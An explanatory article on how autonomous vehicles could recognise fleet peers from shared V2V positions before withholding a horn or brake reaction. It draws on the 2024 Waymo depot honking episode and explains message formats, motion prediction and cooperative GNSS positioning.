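# How autonomous vehicles recognise one another from shared positions before holding back a safety reaction

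## Why a car would need to recognise another car

An autonomous vehicle is a car that drives itself using software. The software uses cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) to estimate where each nearby object is and where it is heading, then steers, brakes and signals accordingly. If an object comes too close or seems likely to hit the car, the car sounds its horn, shows a warning or brakes without needing a person's approval. This automatic response to a perceived hazard is called a *safety reaction*.

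Engineers design safety reactions, such as honking, for streets full of human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, whose next move the software has to guess. In a robotaxi company's parking lot, most of what approaches a car is another car from the same fleet, running the same software, and the two could in principle exchange their positions and plans by radio. A car with that information has little reason to honk. Deliberately withholding a safety reaction that would otherwise go off is called *suppression*, and it is safe only if the approaching object is the car that sent the messages. The car has to check this because it receives the radio message and the camera image separately, and nothing in either one links it to the other.

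### Honking in a San Francisco parking lot

The problem became public in August 2024 at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, but the honking behind it was much older. Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016) describes how the company taught its test cars to honk. At first the horn played only inside the cabin, and test drivers noted whether each beep was appropriate. The engineers worked to reduce false alarms, such as honking at a car that faces the wrong way only because it is halfway through a three-point turn. For a vehicle slowly reversing towards the test car, they chose two short, quiet pips to alert the driver, which assumes that the vehicle has a human driver who can hear them.

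In January 2024, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024), Waymo introduced a feature that made its cars honk when another vehicle backed up too close. It was meant to prevent low-speed collisions, according to a company statement in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. The feature worked well in the city, but Waymo then began to park idle cars in a rented lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, next to blocks of flats. The trouble there started on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Cars returned in the small hours to park and charge, and as they manoeuvred in tight quarters they kept reversing towards one another, which set off the horn each time. Randol White, who lived next door, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb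 peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), that the noise came at any and all hours. Another neighbour, the software engineer Sophia Tung, livestreamed the lot with two cameras, so people could watch the failures of the next two weeks.

Waymo announced a software update on Tuesday 13 August, but the cars honked again that night. According to Newser, the company said the fix had silenced the lot and caused a jam on the street outside. In The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, Tung says several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, got stuck behind one another and honked there. Waymo installed a second fix on Wednesday and closed the cul-de-sac to its cars. A couple of quiet nights followed. At the weekend, so many cars returned at once that a queue formed on the road. One reversed towards the cars behind it, the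 next honked and backed up in turn, and this repeated down the line.

That Monday, 19 August, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined Tung's livestream to apologise and answer questions. By then Waymo had updated all its cars to fix the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*.

In August 2024 Waymo probably stopped the honking by turning the horn off in certain locations, although Engadget's headline suggests that the cars had learned to recognise one another. According to NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco residents speak out as Waymo works to stop honking issues*, the software did not register the neighbouring car as another Waymo and honked as it would at a human driver. The remedy was "a couple of software fixes" that stopped the honking "in and around this lot", which suggests a change tied to location.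 Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, reported that Waymo would love to have a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles as the technology advances, which implies that it had not just installed one. The honking also stopped inside the lot but came back on the road outside, as a location rule would predict. But Waymo did not explain the logic of either patch, and a rule that combined location with something else, such as the kind of vehicle ahead, would also be consistent with what its staff said.

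### Stopping the reaction by place, by type or by identity

To stop the honking, an engineer can make the horn depend on where the car is, what kind of object is approaching, or which particular car is approaching. These rules require very different information.

Suppression by place is the simplest method. The car compares its own position with a map and keeps the horn off inside a marked area. It can get its position by matching its surroundings to a stored map or from GNSS, the general name for systems such as GPS that calculate a receiver's location from the arrival times of satellite signals. The car needs no information about the approaching object, so it also gives no warning to a delivery driver who backs up in the lot without looking. Outside the boundary the car honks as before, as happened in the queue on the road. The cars in that queue both honked at the car in front and backed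 away from it, and the backing away passed the disturbance along. Muting the horn on that stretch of road would have stopped the noise, but the empty cars would still have reversed into one another's space.

Suppression by type relies on the car's sensors. Perception software already sorts objects into cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and it could also pick out, say, a white Jaguar with Waymo's sensors on the roof. A rule against honking at such cars would work on any street. However, a car's appearance does not show who is driving, and a technician who may be moving the car by hand would benefit from a warning. Appearance also does not show what the car will do next. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a recent standoff that began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane, leaving the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi,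 stuck between two Waymos. All three vehicles were robotaxis, but unless the two companies exchange data, a Waymo cannot predict from this what the Cybercab will do.

Suppression by confirmed identity applies to one individual car. The *ego vehicle* is the one sensing and deciding. A *peer* is another vehicle, usually in the same fleet, that shares its position and motion with the ego vehicle over *V2V* (vehicle-to-vehicle) radio and whose messages the ego vehicle is instructed to trust. The ego vehicle does not honk at a particular peer because that peer is reporting where it is and where it is going.

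Only this rule needs shared positions, because the ego vehicle has to match a message to an object. A rule based on place needs only the ego vehicle's own position, and a rule based on type needs only its own sensors. Even when a radio message announcing a nearby peer is genuine, the ego vehicle still has to decide which of the things around it is that peer. Appearance would not have settled this in the San Francisco lot, where Lu counted over three dozen Waymos (*Are AIs talking to each other by honking at 4 a.m.?*). Position can settle it, because the peer can report its position and the ego vehicle can measure that position for itself. If the two values agree, the message and the object probably belong together. A number plate or a printed code could do the same job where a camera has a clean, close view of it, though the peer's plans would still have to come by radio.

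A peer can still be a hazard after a car has confirmed its identity. In December 2025 two empty Waymos touched while one or both were making a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco. The company called it "minor contact at low speed", according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces what Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, about a collision in Phoenix. One Waymo had reversed out of its parking stall and stopped, ready to pull forward and to the left. A second Waymo then reversed out of the next stall, and the first moved forward and struck the second's right side with its front left corner. The recorded speed was 5 mph, and tow trucks took both cars away. Neither account mentions any exchange of positions or plans between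 the cars. Identity is almost enough for a car to decide not to honk, since an empty car gains nothing from a honk. But a car that relaxes its braking near a peer also needs to know the peer's intended path, and needs the peer to keep to it.

### Car A, Car B and a person on foot

Car A is standing still in a depot lane. An object 8 m away is approaching at 2 m/s and will reach Car A in four seconds if nothing changes. Car B, from the same fleet, is nearby and broadcasting its position, and a person may be walking beside it. The object's speed does not show whether it is Car B or a person, because 2 m/s (about 4.5 mph) is ordinary both for a car creeping through a depot and for a person in a hurry.

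Car A can hold back its horn if the approaching object is Car B. Car B estimates its own position and transmits it, along with its speed, heading, size, a time stamp and, in some systems, its planned path. Car A receives the message, checks that the sender is trusted, and predicts Car B's current position, because the message is slightly old. Car A's sensors also maintain a *track* of the object, which is a running estimate of its position and motion, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. If the predicted position agrees closely enough with the track, and no other track fits as well, Car A accepts that the object is Car B. It then checks that Car B's plan keeps the two cars apart and that the sensors show nobody else at risk before holding back the horn. If any step fails, the horn sounds as it would for an unrecognised object.

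The example includes a person because the comparison is based on distance. Someone walking a metre from the side of Car B is a metre from a place where Car A expects to find a peer, and an ordinary satellite fix can be wrong by more than that. A careless comparison could therefore mistake the pedestrian for Car B. This would do no harm at first, since a stationary car poses little risk to a person walking up to it. The danger begins when Car A pulls out, relying on Car B's plan while the pedestrian is in front of it. A visitor's van backing down the lane with an inattentive driver could be misidentified in the same way, but then the missing honk would matter at once. Car A is already stopped, so braking cannot help, and the horn is its main remaining protection.

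### An unneeded reaction and a missed one

Car A can make a mistake by honking at Car B needlessly or by staying silent when something calls for a reaction.

Needless honking disturbed San Francisco residents' sleep for weeks. In Santa Monica, noise from Waymo's operations led to a court case, although the complaint concerned the general noise, lights and traffic of two charging lots, not the horn. *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (City of Santa Monica, 2026) announced in July that the Los Angeles County Superior Court had barred Waymo from using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) reported that a higher court overturned the order in September, so Waymo may work there overnight again until the nuisance case comes to trial. Needless braking is worse than needless honking,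 since it jolts passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

A missed reaction can cost a life. On 23 January 2026, also in Santa Monica, a student got out of a car in a queue of stopped vehicles and crossed quickly in front of it into the path of a Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the speed at contact at under 6 mph, after hard braking. The student fell, got up and walked to the kerb. The collision involved no peer and no suppressed reaction, but it shows how much one withheld reaction could matter. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if some rule had held the brakes back, the car would have struck the student with about eight times the energy.

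The errors also differ in how readily people notice and report them. In San Francisco, people complained about needless honking, filmed it and got it changed within about three weeks. A car that wrongly takes a stranger for a peer stays silent, and this can happen many times without consequence or report before somebody is in the way. Complaints will therefore push a company towards more suppression, whatever the true balance of harm. In the depot lane, a neighbour may lose some sleep because of a wrong honk, but a wrong silence may do a pedestrian much greater harm. How sure Car A must be that the object is Car B depends on the ratio between those two harms.

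## What cars tell each other, and where the sender is by the time the message is used

Car A's sensors show an object 8 m away, and a radio message shows where Car B was a moment ago. Before Car A can compare the two positions, it has to read the message correctly and work out how far Car B has moved since. Both steps depend on the message format, which differs between the United States, Europe and China. In all three, each car repeatedly broadcasts a short status report to every receiver in range.

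### The American Basic Safety Message

The American status report is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). The *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, divides the BSM into core data, which every message contains, and optional data. Kitt, a software library for building the messages, lists the core fields: a message counter, a temporary identifier, a time stamp, latitude, longitude, elevation, an estimate of the position's accuracy, gear, speed, heading, steering-wheel angle, acceleration, brake status and the vehicle's size.

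The SAE standard fixes the format and mostly leaves performance to other documents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) worked out how accurate each field should be when it proposed in January 2017 to make V2V radio compulsory in new cars. Under the proposal of NHTSA (2017), every car would have broadcast ten times a second, with a range of at least 300 m in all directions and these tolerances:

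| Field | Proposed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time stamp | 1 millisecond |
| Latitude and longitude | 1.5 m |
| Elevation | 3 m |
| Speed | 0.28 m/s (1 km/h) |
| Heading | 2° above 12.5 m/s, 3° below |
| Acceleration, forward and sideways | 0.3 m/s² |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) | 0.5° per second |
| Steering-wheel angle | 5° |
| Length and width | 0.2 m |

NHTSA chose 1.5 m because it is half the width of a lane, so a warning system could tell whether another car was in the same lane. That is too coarse for the depot, where a person walking a metre from Car B would be inside the tolerance. It is also one standard deviation under good satellite reception, so many reported positions could be off by more than 1.5 m.

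Several smaller rules matter more in a car park than on a road. Each car reports the position of the centre of a rectangle drawn round it, mirrors included, because without an agreed point the reports could differ by metres. Heading means the direction the car is moving, whichever way its nose points, so Car A also needs the gear field to work out that a car is reversing. Satellite receivers measure heading poorly at very low speeds, so NHTSA proposed that a car slowing below 1.11 m/s should keep sending its last good heading until it exceeded 1.39 m/s. Car B, at 2 m/s, is fast enough to report a live value, but a car creeping out of its stall on full steering lock could broadcast the direction it had before it began to turn.

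A car that has just started may not be sending messages yet. The proposal allowed two seconds between selecting a gear and the first message, which is long enough for a robotaxi to leave its stall before sending one. This requirement did not apply to cars starting in a parking garage, because NHTSA saw no practical way for them to find their position quickly by GPS.

### The European Cooperative Awareness Message

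The European equivalent is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, divides it into a header, which gives the sender's identifier, and several containers. The basic container gives the type of sender and its latest position, and the high-frequency container holds fast-changing values such as speed and heading. A car adds a low-frequency container, with data such as the state of its lights, no more than once every half second.

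The position in a CAM is the middle of the car's front edge, while the position in a BSM is the centre of the car. On a car 4.6 m long, those points are 2.3 m apart. A receiver that mixed them up would place Car B half a car length from its true position, so it has to convert between them using the reported length and heading.

The two systems also differ in how often a car transmits. A car normally sends a BSM ten times a second, unless the radio channel is congested. A European car sends a new message when its heading has changed by more than 4°, its position by more than 4 m or its speed by more than 0.5 m/s since its last message, and it checks for these changes at least every tenth of a second. If nothing has changed that much, it sends a new message one second after the last.

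Under this rule, Car A receives only one message a second from Car B when Car B drives straight at a steady 2 m/s, because Car B needs two seconds to cover 4 m and the one-second limit comes first. On a bend of 6 m radius, Car B's heading changes by 4° every 0.2 seconds, and the rate rises to about three messages a second.

Measurements on real cars agree fairly well with this arithmetic. Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger (2023), in *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes*, recorded the broadcasts of three Volkswagen models near Ingolstadt in Germany. The cars averaged about three messages a second in town, five on rural roads and seven on the motorway. While parking, they averaged between 2.5 and 3.4 a second, but the most common rate was one a second. These averages come from a few runs by one driver, though the rates follow from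 the rule and should hold broadly for other makes.

A fleet operator could raise the low message rate while staying within the standard. An annex to ETSI's document describes how an application in the car can request a shorter interval between messages, down to a tenth of a second, as long as the radio channel has room. A depot mode could make that request whenever a car enters the lot.

Both formats have room for the sender's estimate of its accuracy, which Car A needs to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate, but in practice these fields may be empty. Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024), in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, compared the same three models with a reference system accurate to a centimetre. Only the heading arrived with an accuracy value, and that value was unreliable because in fast, tight turns the cars reported their heading as more accurate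 than it was. A receiver that gets no accuracy value has to assume poor accuracy or measure the sender's errors itself.

### Temporary identifiers

Every BSM carries a temporary identifier, a random number with about 4.3 billion possible values. A receiver can use it to tell that ten messages came from the same car, but not which car that is. Under NHTSA's proposal, the number would change every five minutes, together with the security certificate that vouches for the sender, and privately owned cars could not transmit anything that identified the vehicle or its owner. The aim was to stop someone with a set of roadside receivers from following a particular driver around town.

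The cars that Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger tested changed their identifiers after 17.5 to 28.5 minutes. A European industry consortium recommends changing them much more often, every 800 m or every two to six minutes, but ETSI had set no requirement.

When a car changes its identifier, one sender falls silent and a new one appears at almost the same place. Car A can guess that they are the same car because the new position continues the old motion, but in a lot full of similar cars the guess can be wrong. Car A has to establish again whatever it knew about the old identifier, including which object in view it belonged to. The privacy gain is small here because an empty robotaxi has no driver to protect, although a passenger's journey may still deserve protection once the car is on the road.

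### Messages that carry a plan

A status report describes the sender's present state, but a BSM can also include a history of up to 23 recent points and a predicted path. The predicted path is a single circular arc, which the sender can compute from its speed and yaw rate. A very large radius stands for a straight line. The arc shows where the car would go if it kept turning as it is now, so it leaves out any maneuver the car has decided on but not begun. If Car B is about to stop and reverse into a stall, its arc still runs straight ahead.

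*Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Message and the European Maneuver Coordination Message as counterparts that let vehicles share and coordinate planned trajectories. These messages are separate from the status report, so a car can broadcast valid BSMs without revealing its plans.

### Open broadcasts and private fleet channels

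The standards exist so that cars of different makes can understand one another, which a fleet whose cars all run the same software does not need. SAE International notes that its messages can travel over cellular networks, Wi-Fi or any other medium that is good enough for the application. ETSI likewise lets parties who exchange messages over the internet agree on their own security and sharing methods.

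On a private channel, Car B could send a permanent fleet number, its assigned stall and its full planned path as often as the operator liked. The operator controls both ends, so it can guarantee that accuracy fields contain real values. However, cars outside the fleet do not receive the messages. If the messages pass through a cellular network and a company server, they also arrive later than direct radio messages, and they stop when the network does. A fleet could reasonably use direct radio for position, which needs to be current, and the private channel for plans and fleet numbers.

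Two robotaxis of different companies have much less information about each other. In the Austin standoff between a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, Alvarez mentions no communication between them. If both had carried standard American radios, each would have received the other's position, speed, gear, braking and size, even with a truck in between. Neither would have learned which company the other belonged to, or whether it meant to back out or wait. The European format has a vehicle role code for taxis, but none for the company operating the taxi. Manoeuvre messages could fill the gap if both companies adopted them and each was willing to act on a rival's stated plan. Such meetings are likely to become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's Robotaxi service had more than 1,000 vehicles registered in Texas by late October 2026.

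### Deployment in the United States, Europe and China

No US federal rule requires carmakers to fit V2V radio. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) withdrew the 2017 proposal for one, though it still describes the radio's advantage over cameras and other on-board sensors, which is that it can receive messages around corners and in bad weather or poor light. An American robotaxi company that wants its cars to recognise one another by radio must therefore install the equipment voluntarily, and can expect few other cars on the street to respond.

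Europe has had equipped cars on sale since 2019, again because a manufacturer chose to fit the technology. When the Ingolstadt researchers ran their tests in 2022, the Volkswagen Golf 8, ID.3 and ID.4 were the only V2V-capable models on the EU market. Volkswagen used the technology only in Europe. Radio contact was still the exception on the road in 2026, judging by a trial in Rotterdam. *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (Khoshkdahan, Arockiasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested a robot that stops traffic at a blind junction. Cameras recorded 798 approaching vehicles in four hours, and the team had an ID.4 drive past repeatedly to supply CAMs. The researchers treat the low share of equipped cars as a basic problem that any such system must work around.

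China has its own message set. CSAE (2017), the Chinese automotive engineers' standard, draws on both the SAE and the ETSI documents. *Specification of Chinese Vehicle-2-X Message*, from AUTOSAR, an international partnership of carmakers and suppliers, covers a Chinese Basic Safety Message, so a supplier can build support for it into a car's standard software. A specification is weak evidence of use, though, and doesn't show how many Chinese cars broadcast. In all three markets, a fleet can rely on hearing the cars it has equipped itself, but it cannot assume that no other car is there because it hears nothing.

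### Moving an old position forward

By the time Car A uses a message, Car B has moved from the position it reported. Car A first computes the message's age, τ, by subtracting the time stamp from the present time. In a CAM, the time stamp records when the sender determined its position, not when it sent the message. The age therefore includes the radio delay, any wait inside Car A, and the sender's processing time, for which ETSI allows up to 50 milliseconds.

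The European stamp saves space by using a counter of milliseconds that restarts at zero every 65.536 seconds. If the stamp reads 65,500 and Car A's own counter reads 164, the subtraction gives a negative number, so Car A adds 65,536 and gets an age of 200 milliseconds. A message exactly one cycle old would look new, but this can't happen under ETSI's usual radio protocol, which limits a packet's lifetime to one second.

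The simplest motion model assumes *constant velocity*, meaning that Car B has kept its speed and direction since the stamp. With reported position (x₀, y₀), speed v and direction of travel θ, the predicted position is

x = x₀ + v τ cos θ
y = y₀ + v τ sin θ

Here θ is the angle from the x axis. Messages give heading clockwise from north, so the receiver converts it first. The distance moved is speed times age. Car B, at 2 m/s, has moved 0.4 m by the time its message is 0.2 seconds old, and a car at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 m after 0.1 seconds. On the European schedule, with one message a second, Car B moves 2 m between reports, so Car A would be badly wrong if it used the last reported position without correcting it.

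A better model takes account of acceleration and turning, since the messages report both. *Constant turn rate and acceleration* assumes that the reported acceleration a and yaw rate ω (in radians per second) stay fixed. The speed after τ seconds is v + aτ and the direction is θ + ωτ. Adding up the motion over that time gives

x = x₀ + [(v + aτ) sin(θ + ωτ) − v sin θ] / ω + a [cos(θ + ωτ) − cos θ] / ω²
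y = y₀ + [v cos θ − (v + aτ) cos(θ + ωτ)] / ω + a [sin(θ + ωτ) − sin θ] / ω²

If a is zero, the path is a circular arc of radius v/ω, the same as in the BSM's path prediction. If ω is close to zero, the formulas divide by a number near zero, so the software switches to a straight line of length vτ + ½aτ².

The extra terms matter only when messages are old. Suppose Car B rounds a bend of 6 m radius at 2 m/s. A straight-line prediction of its position is off by about a centimetre after 0.2 seconds and by about a third of a metre after a full second. Car A could assume constant velocity if it received ten messages a second, but would need the turning model if it received only one.

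Neither model can allow for a change that happens after the message's timestamp. If Car B starts to accelerate or brake at a rate a that the message did not include, the prediction is wrong by ½aτ². Under hard braking, at 8 m/s², the error is 0.04 m after 0.1 seconds and 4 m after one second. Cars send messages often mainly because the error grows with the square of the message's age. If Car B is braking, the formula applies only until the car stops. Braking at 8 m/s² from 2 m/s, it would stop after 0.25 seconds and 0.25 m, so a prediction one second ahead would be wrong by 1.75 m. The error reaches 4 m after one second only if the car was going at least 8 m/s.

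The reported speed may be wrong. At a steady pace, the speeds that Bauder and colleagues checked against their reference system were within 1 km/h on average, which adds less than 6 cm to a prediction over 0.2 seconds. Under full braking, the median speed error was 4.2 km/h for the newest car, the ID.4, and 17.1 km/h for the oldest, the Golf 8. Over 0.2 seconds, those errors shift the predicted position by 0.23 m and 0.95 m, while leaving braking out of the motion model shifts it by 0.16 m. A late or smoothed speed reading can therefore cause a larger error than the simple motion model during hard braking, when the position matters most. The tests began at 30 km/h or more, so the effect should be much smaller in a slow depot lane.

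Under Europe's sending rule, Car B would have sent a new message if its speed had changed by more than 0.5 m/s. Unless a message has gone missing or congestion has delayed it, Car A can therefore take a silence of up to a second to mean that Car B is still moving at nearly the speed it last reported. A constant-velocity prediction should then be within about half a metre of Car B's true position.

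### Extrapolating or following an announced path

A motion model predicts Car B's position from its past movement. If Car B announces its path, Car A can instead look up Car B's planned position. The path is a list of points with times, so Car A finds the position at a given moment by interpolating between the points just before and after that moment.

In the depot, a constant-velocity prediction and the announced path can give opposite answers about whether two cars will collide. Suppose Car B plans to drive 4 m towards Car A, brake gently at 1 m/s² and stop 2 m short. At constant velocity it would hit Car A in four seconds, but on its announced path it has stopped by then. Both methods are good enough for estimating Car B's current position, and the constant-velocity prediction is simpler. However, a horn or brake decision depends on the next few seconds, and only the announced path includes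 Car B's planned stop.

Lost messages affect shared positions and announced paths differently. NHTSA's proposal tolerated the loss of up to one packet in ten. Each message carries a counter that runs from 0 to 127 and then restarts, so the receiver can tell when one is missing. At ten messages a second, a single loss adds 0.1 seconds to the age of the position. At one message a second, it leaves Car A with a position two seconds old, and in that time Car B has covered 4 m, half the distance between them. An announced path that covers the next five seconds stays usable through the same gap, as long as Car B keeps to it. A loss is far more serious when the missing message revised the path, because Car A goes on using a plan that Car B has abandoned and cannot tell this from the old message.

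A crowded lot alone does not make message losses likely. Forty cars each sending ten messages a second, at the 350-byte average found in a European survey, would produce about 1.1 million bits a second, and NHTSA proposed a channel rate of 6 million. But Lusvarghi and colleagues write that in the first deployments in Europe and the United States, status reports share a single channel with planned paths and lists of detected objects. When that channel fills up, congestion control can block a message before it is sent.

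If the two cars' clocks disagree, Car A places Car B too far forward or back along its path, by Car B's speed times the disagreement. NHTSA's tolerance of one millisecond shifts the position by 2 mm at 2 m/s. A disagreement of 0.1 seconds shifts it by 0.2 m at that speed and 1.5 m at 15 m/s. While Car B stands still, the clock error doesn't affect its extrapolated position, but it does affect a planned path, because a plan to pull out at a given second starts early or late by the size of the error. Cars normally take their time from satellites, which keeps the error tiny in the open, but their clocks may drift if they stay long enough in a covered depot.

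The hardest failure is a change of plan. If a person steps out in front of Car B and it brakes, its announced path and the path extrapolated from its last status report are at first both wrong by the same ½aτ². The next status report corrects the extrapolation, but the announced path stays wrong until Car B works out a new one and Car A receives it. Car A can catch the error sooner by checking each new status report against the announced path. If the reported position or speed differs from that path by more than ordinary measurement error, Car A should drop the path and go back to the motion model, without waiting for Car B to announce the change.

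## How cars estimate their positions together

Car A's prediction of Car B's position can be no more accurate than the position Car B sent. Car B broadcasts a latitude and longitude, while Car A's sensors measure an object's distance and direction from Car A. To compare the two, Car A must use its estimate of its own position, so an error in that estimate shifts the comparison as much as an equal error in Car B's position.

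### What one car can work out alone

A GNSS receiver multiplies the travel time of each satellite's signal by the speed of light to get a distance. Engineers call this distance a *pseudorange* because it includes the error of the receiver's cheap clock. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error together. But the satellites' clocks and orbits also have small errors, and the atmosphere delays the signals. According to *Location as a service with a MEC architecture* (Schahn, Kouril and colleagues, 2026), these errors often add up to more than 5 m.

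Tall buildings make this worse. A signal can bounce off a wall and arrive late (*multipath*), and if the building blocks the direct path, only the late copy arrives. In *UrbanV2X*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested *real-time kinematic* positioning (RTK) on an instrumented car in Hong Kong. RTK corrects a car's satellite measurements with those of a fixed receiver at a surveyed point, and can be accurate to centimetres under open sky. Its root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) was 18.6 m on a 1.8 km loop between high-rise buildings, and 15.0 m with the car parked beside a roundabout for half an hour. Both are larger than the 8 m between Car A and the approaching object. Better equipment can be much more accurate. The team's reference system, which coupled a high-grade receiver to a fibre-optic gyroscope, had a rated error of 5 cm.

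Wheel sensors and inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure movement, so a car can use them to estimate its position when it loses satellite reception, but their errors accumulate. A 1% error in the software's value for the wheel's circumference puts the estimate off by 2 cm after 2 m and by 10 m after a kilometre.

Lidar can correct that drift if the car has a detailed map. The software shifts and turns the latest scan until its walls, kerbs and poles line up with those on the map, and the shift gives the car's position. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi et al., 2026) therefore classes a stored map, like GNSS, as a source of absolute position, and wheel sensors, inertial sensors and lidar without a map as sources of relative position. Without a stored map, two programs that combined lidar with inertial sensors and built their own map as they went were off by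 19 m and 29 m on the Hong Kong loop. A mapped depot should suit lidar well, although rows of parked cars can hide the walls the software needs.

### Why the gap between two cars is easier to measure

Two receivers a few metres apart pick up the same satellites through the same air, so they share most of their errors. If both estimated positions are 5 m too far east, the separation between them is still right.

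Subtracting the raw measurements removes the shared part. Car A's pseudorange to satellite s is

ρ(A,s) = r(A,s) + clock(A) + common(s) + e(A,s)

where r is the true distance, clock(A) is the receiver's clock error expressed in metres, common(s) covers the satellite's clock and the atmosphere, and e is whatever affects this one measurement, such as noise and multipath. Car B's equation has the same form. Subtracting Car B's pseudorange from Car A's removes common(s). Doing the same for another satellite and subtracting again removes both receiver clocks, which leaves

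D = [r(A,1) − r(B,1)] − [r(A,2) − r(B,2)] + leftover e terms

In an invented example with two satellites, satellite 1 has a common error of 6.0 m and satellite 2 has one of 2.5 m. Car A's clock adds 30 m, Car B's subtracts 12 m, and the individual errors are a few tenths of a metre.

| Error in metres | Satellite 1 | Satellite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 6.0 + 30 + 0.3 = 36.3 | 2.5 + 30 − 0.2 = 32.3 |
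| Car B | 6.0 − 12 + 0.1 = −5.9 | 2.5 − 12 + 0.4 = −9.1 |
| Car A minus Car B | 42.2 | 41.4 |

The two differences disagree by only 0.8 m, all because of the individual errors. The satellites are so far away that the lines from both cars to one satellite are practically parallel, so D equals (u₁ − u₂)·b, where u₁ and u₂ are the directions to the satellites and b is the arrow from Car A to Car B. Four satellites that both cars can see give three such equations, enough to solve for b.

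D contains four individual errors, so if these are independent and equally large, its standard deviation is twice that of a single measurement. The subtraction also does not remove multipath. *GLIO2* (2026), which describes a positioning system that uses this double difference, identifies reflected and blocked signals as the main errors left in city streets.

It is less clear whether neighbouring receivers suffer similar multipath. When Qin and colleagues replaced a distant official reference station with a roadside receiver near their parked car, the error fell from 15.0 m to 8.4 m. They credit the shorter distance and similar multipath at both points. Calatrava, Medina and Closas (2025), in *Cooperative Differential GNSS Positioning*, treat multipath as largely unrelated between receivers, because it depends on each one's immediate surroundings. The remaining 8.4 m error suggests little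 of the multipath cancelled. In the depot, if Car B stands against a wall and Car A in the open, differencing may reduce the error much less than the table suggests.

Status messages contain computed positions, so a fleet would have to send pseudoranges another way, such as over a private channel. Subtracting the computed positions works nearly as well as using pseudoranges if both receivers used the same satellites and similar processing. It fails if Car A takes its position from GNSS and Car B from a lidar map, because the two positions then have no shared error to cancel.

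Subtracting one reported position from another gives the separation between two road users but does not correct the error their positions share. Schahn and colleagues use a map to estimate that error. Their software lists every way of assigning the nearby road users to lanes and favours the one whose spacing best matches the measured spacing. In a simulation with one car and two cyclists, they gave every position the same 11.3 m error plus individual noise. With 0.5 m of noise, the method chose the right lane 91% of the time and cut the average error to under 3 m. With 4 m of noise, about a third of the lane assignments were wrong. Because the simulation assumed a shared error, the results show how well the method works under that assumption, but not how closely the errors of real receivers match.

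Receivers can measure distance much more precisely than with pseudoranges alone by also measuring the phase of the radio wave. The wave is about 19 cm long, and a receiver can measure a small fraction of that, but it has to work out how many whole waves lie between it and the satellite. RTK is accurate to centimetres when it finds the right whole number. When tall buildings interrupt the signal, the receiver loses count, which is called a *cycle slip*. *A Survey on Cooperative Positioning Using GNSS Measurements* (2024) lists cycle slips among the main urban problems, along with blocked signals and multipath.

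Calatrava and colleagues asked whether many users could make up for a cheap, noisy reference station. The station's noise enters every user's corrections, so a central computer that processes all the users' data together can estimate and remove it. A station as noisy as a car's own receiver doubles the variance of that car's estimated position. By the study's formulas, ten other users with an excellent view of the sky reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.09, which makes the typical error about a quarter smaller. Simulations with 10,000 runs per setting agreed with the theory. But a car gains nothing if the other users receive signals from exactly the same satellites as it does, or from none of the same ones. Cars in one depot lane mostly have the same strip of sky in view, so they would gain little. The study also leaves out multipath.

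### Predict, measure, exchange, update

*Cooperative localisation* lets one car improve its position using another car's estimate and a measurement between them. Each car repeats a cycle:

1. It predicts its new position from its wheel and inertial sensors, and increases its uncertainty to allow for their errors.
2. It measures a neighbour. A radio can supply the distance, a camera the direction, and lidar the position and heading.
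3. It receives the neighbour's estimate, with its uncertainty.
4. It combines its prediction with the position that the measurement implies, giving more weight to the more certain of the two.

Suppose Car A has matched its lidar to the depot map and estimates its position as 0 m along the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Car B has just come out of a covered ramp. A second ago, it estimated its position as 11.5 m, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 3.96 m². Its wheels have since recorded 2 m of travel towards Car A, which adds 0.04 m² to the variance. Car B therefore predicts that it is at 9.5 m, with a variance of 4 m², or a standard deviation of 2 m.

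Now a radio measures 8.0 m between the cars, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Car A's position plus this distance puts Car B at 8.0 m, with a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 m². Car B's weight for this information is

K = 4 / (4 + 0.02) = 0.995

and its new position is 9.5 + 0.995 × (8.0 − 9.5) = 8.01 m. Its new variance is (1 − 0.995) × 4, or about 0.02 m², so its standard deviation has fallen from 2 m to 0.14 m. Car A can run the same calculation the other way round, but the weight is then 0.0025 and its estimate moves by less than half a centimetre. Bad information does little harm as long as its stated uncertainty is honest.

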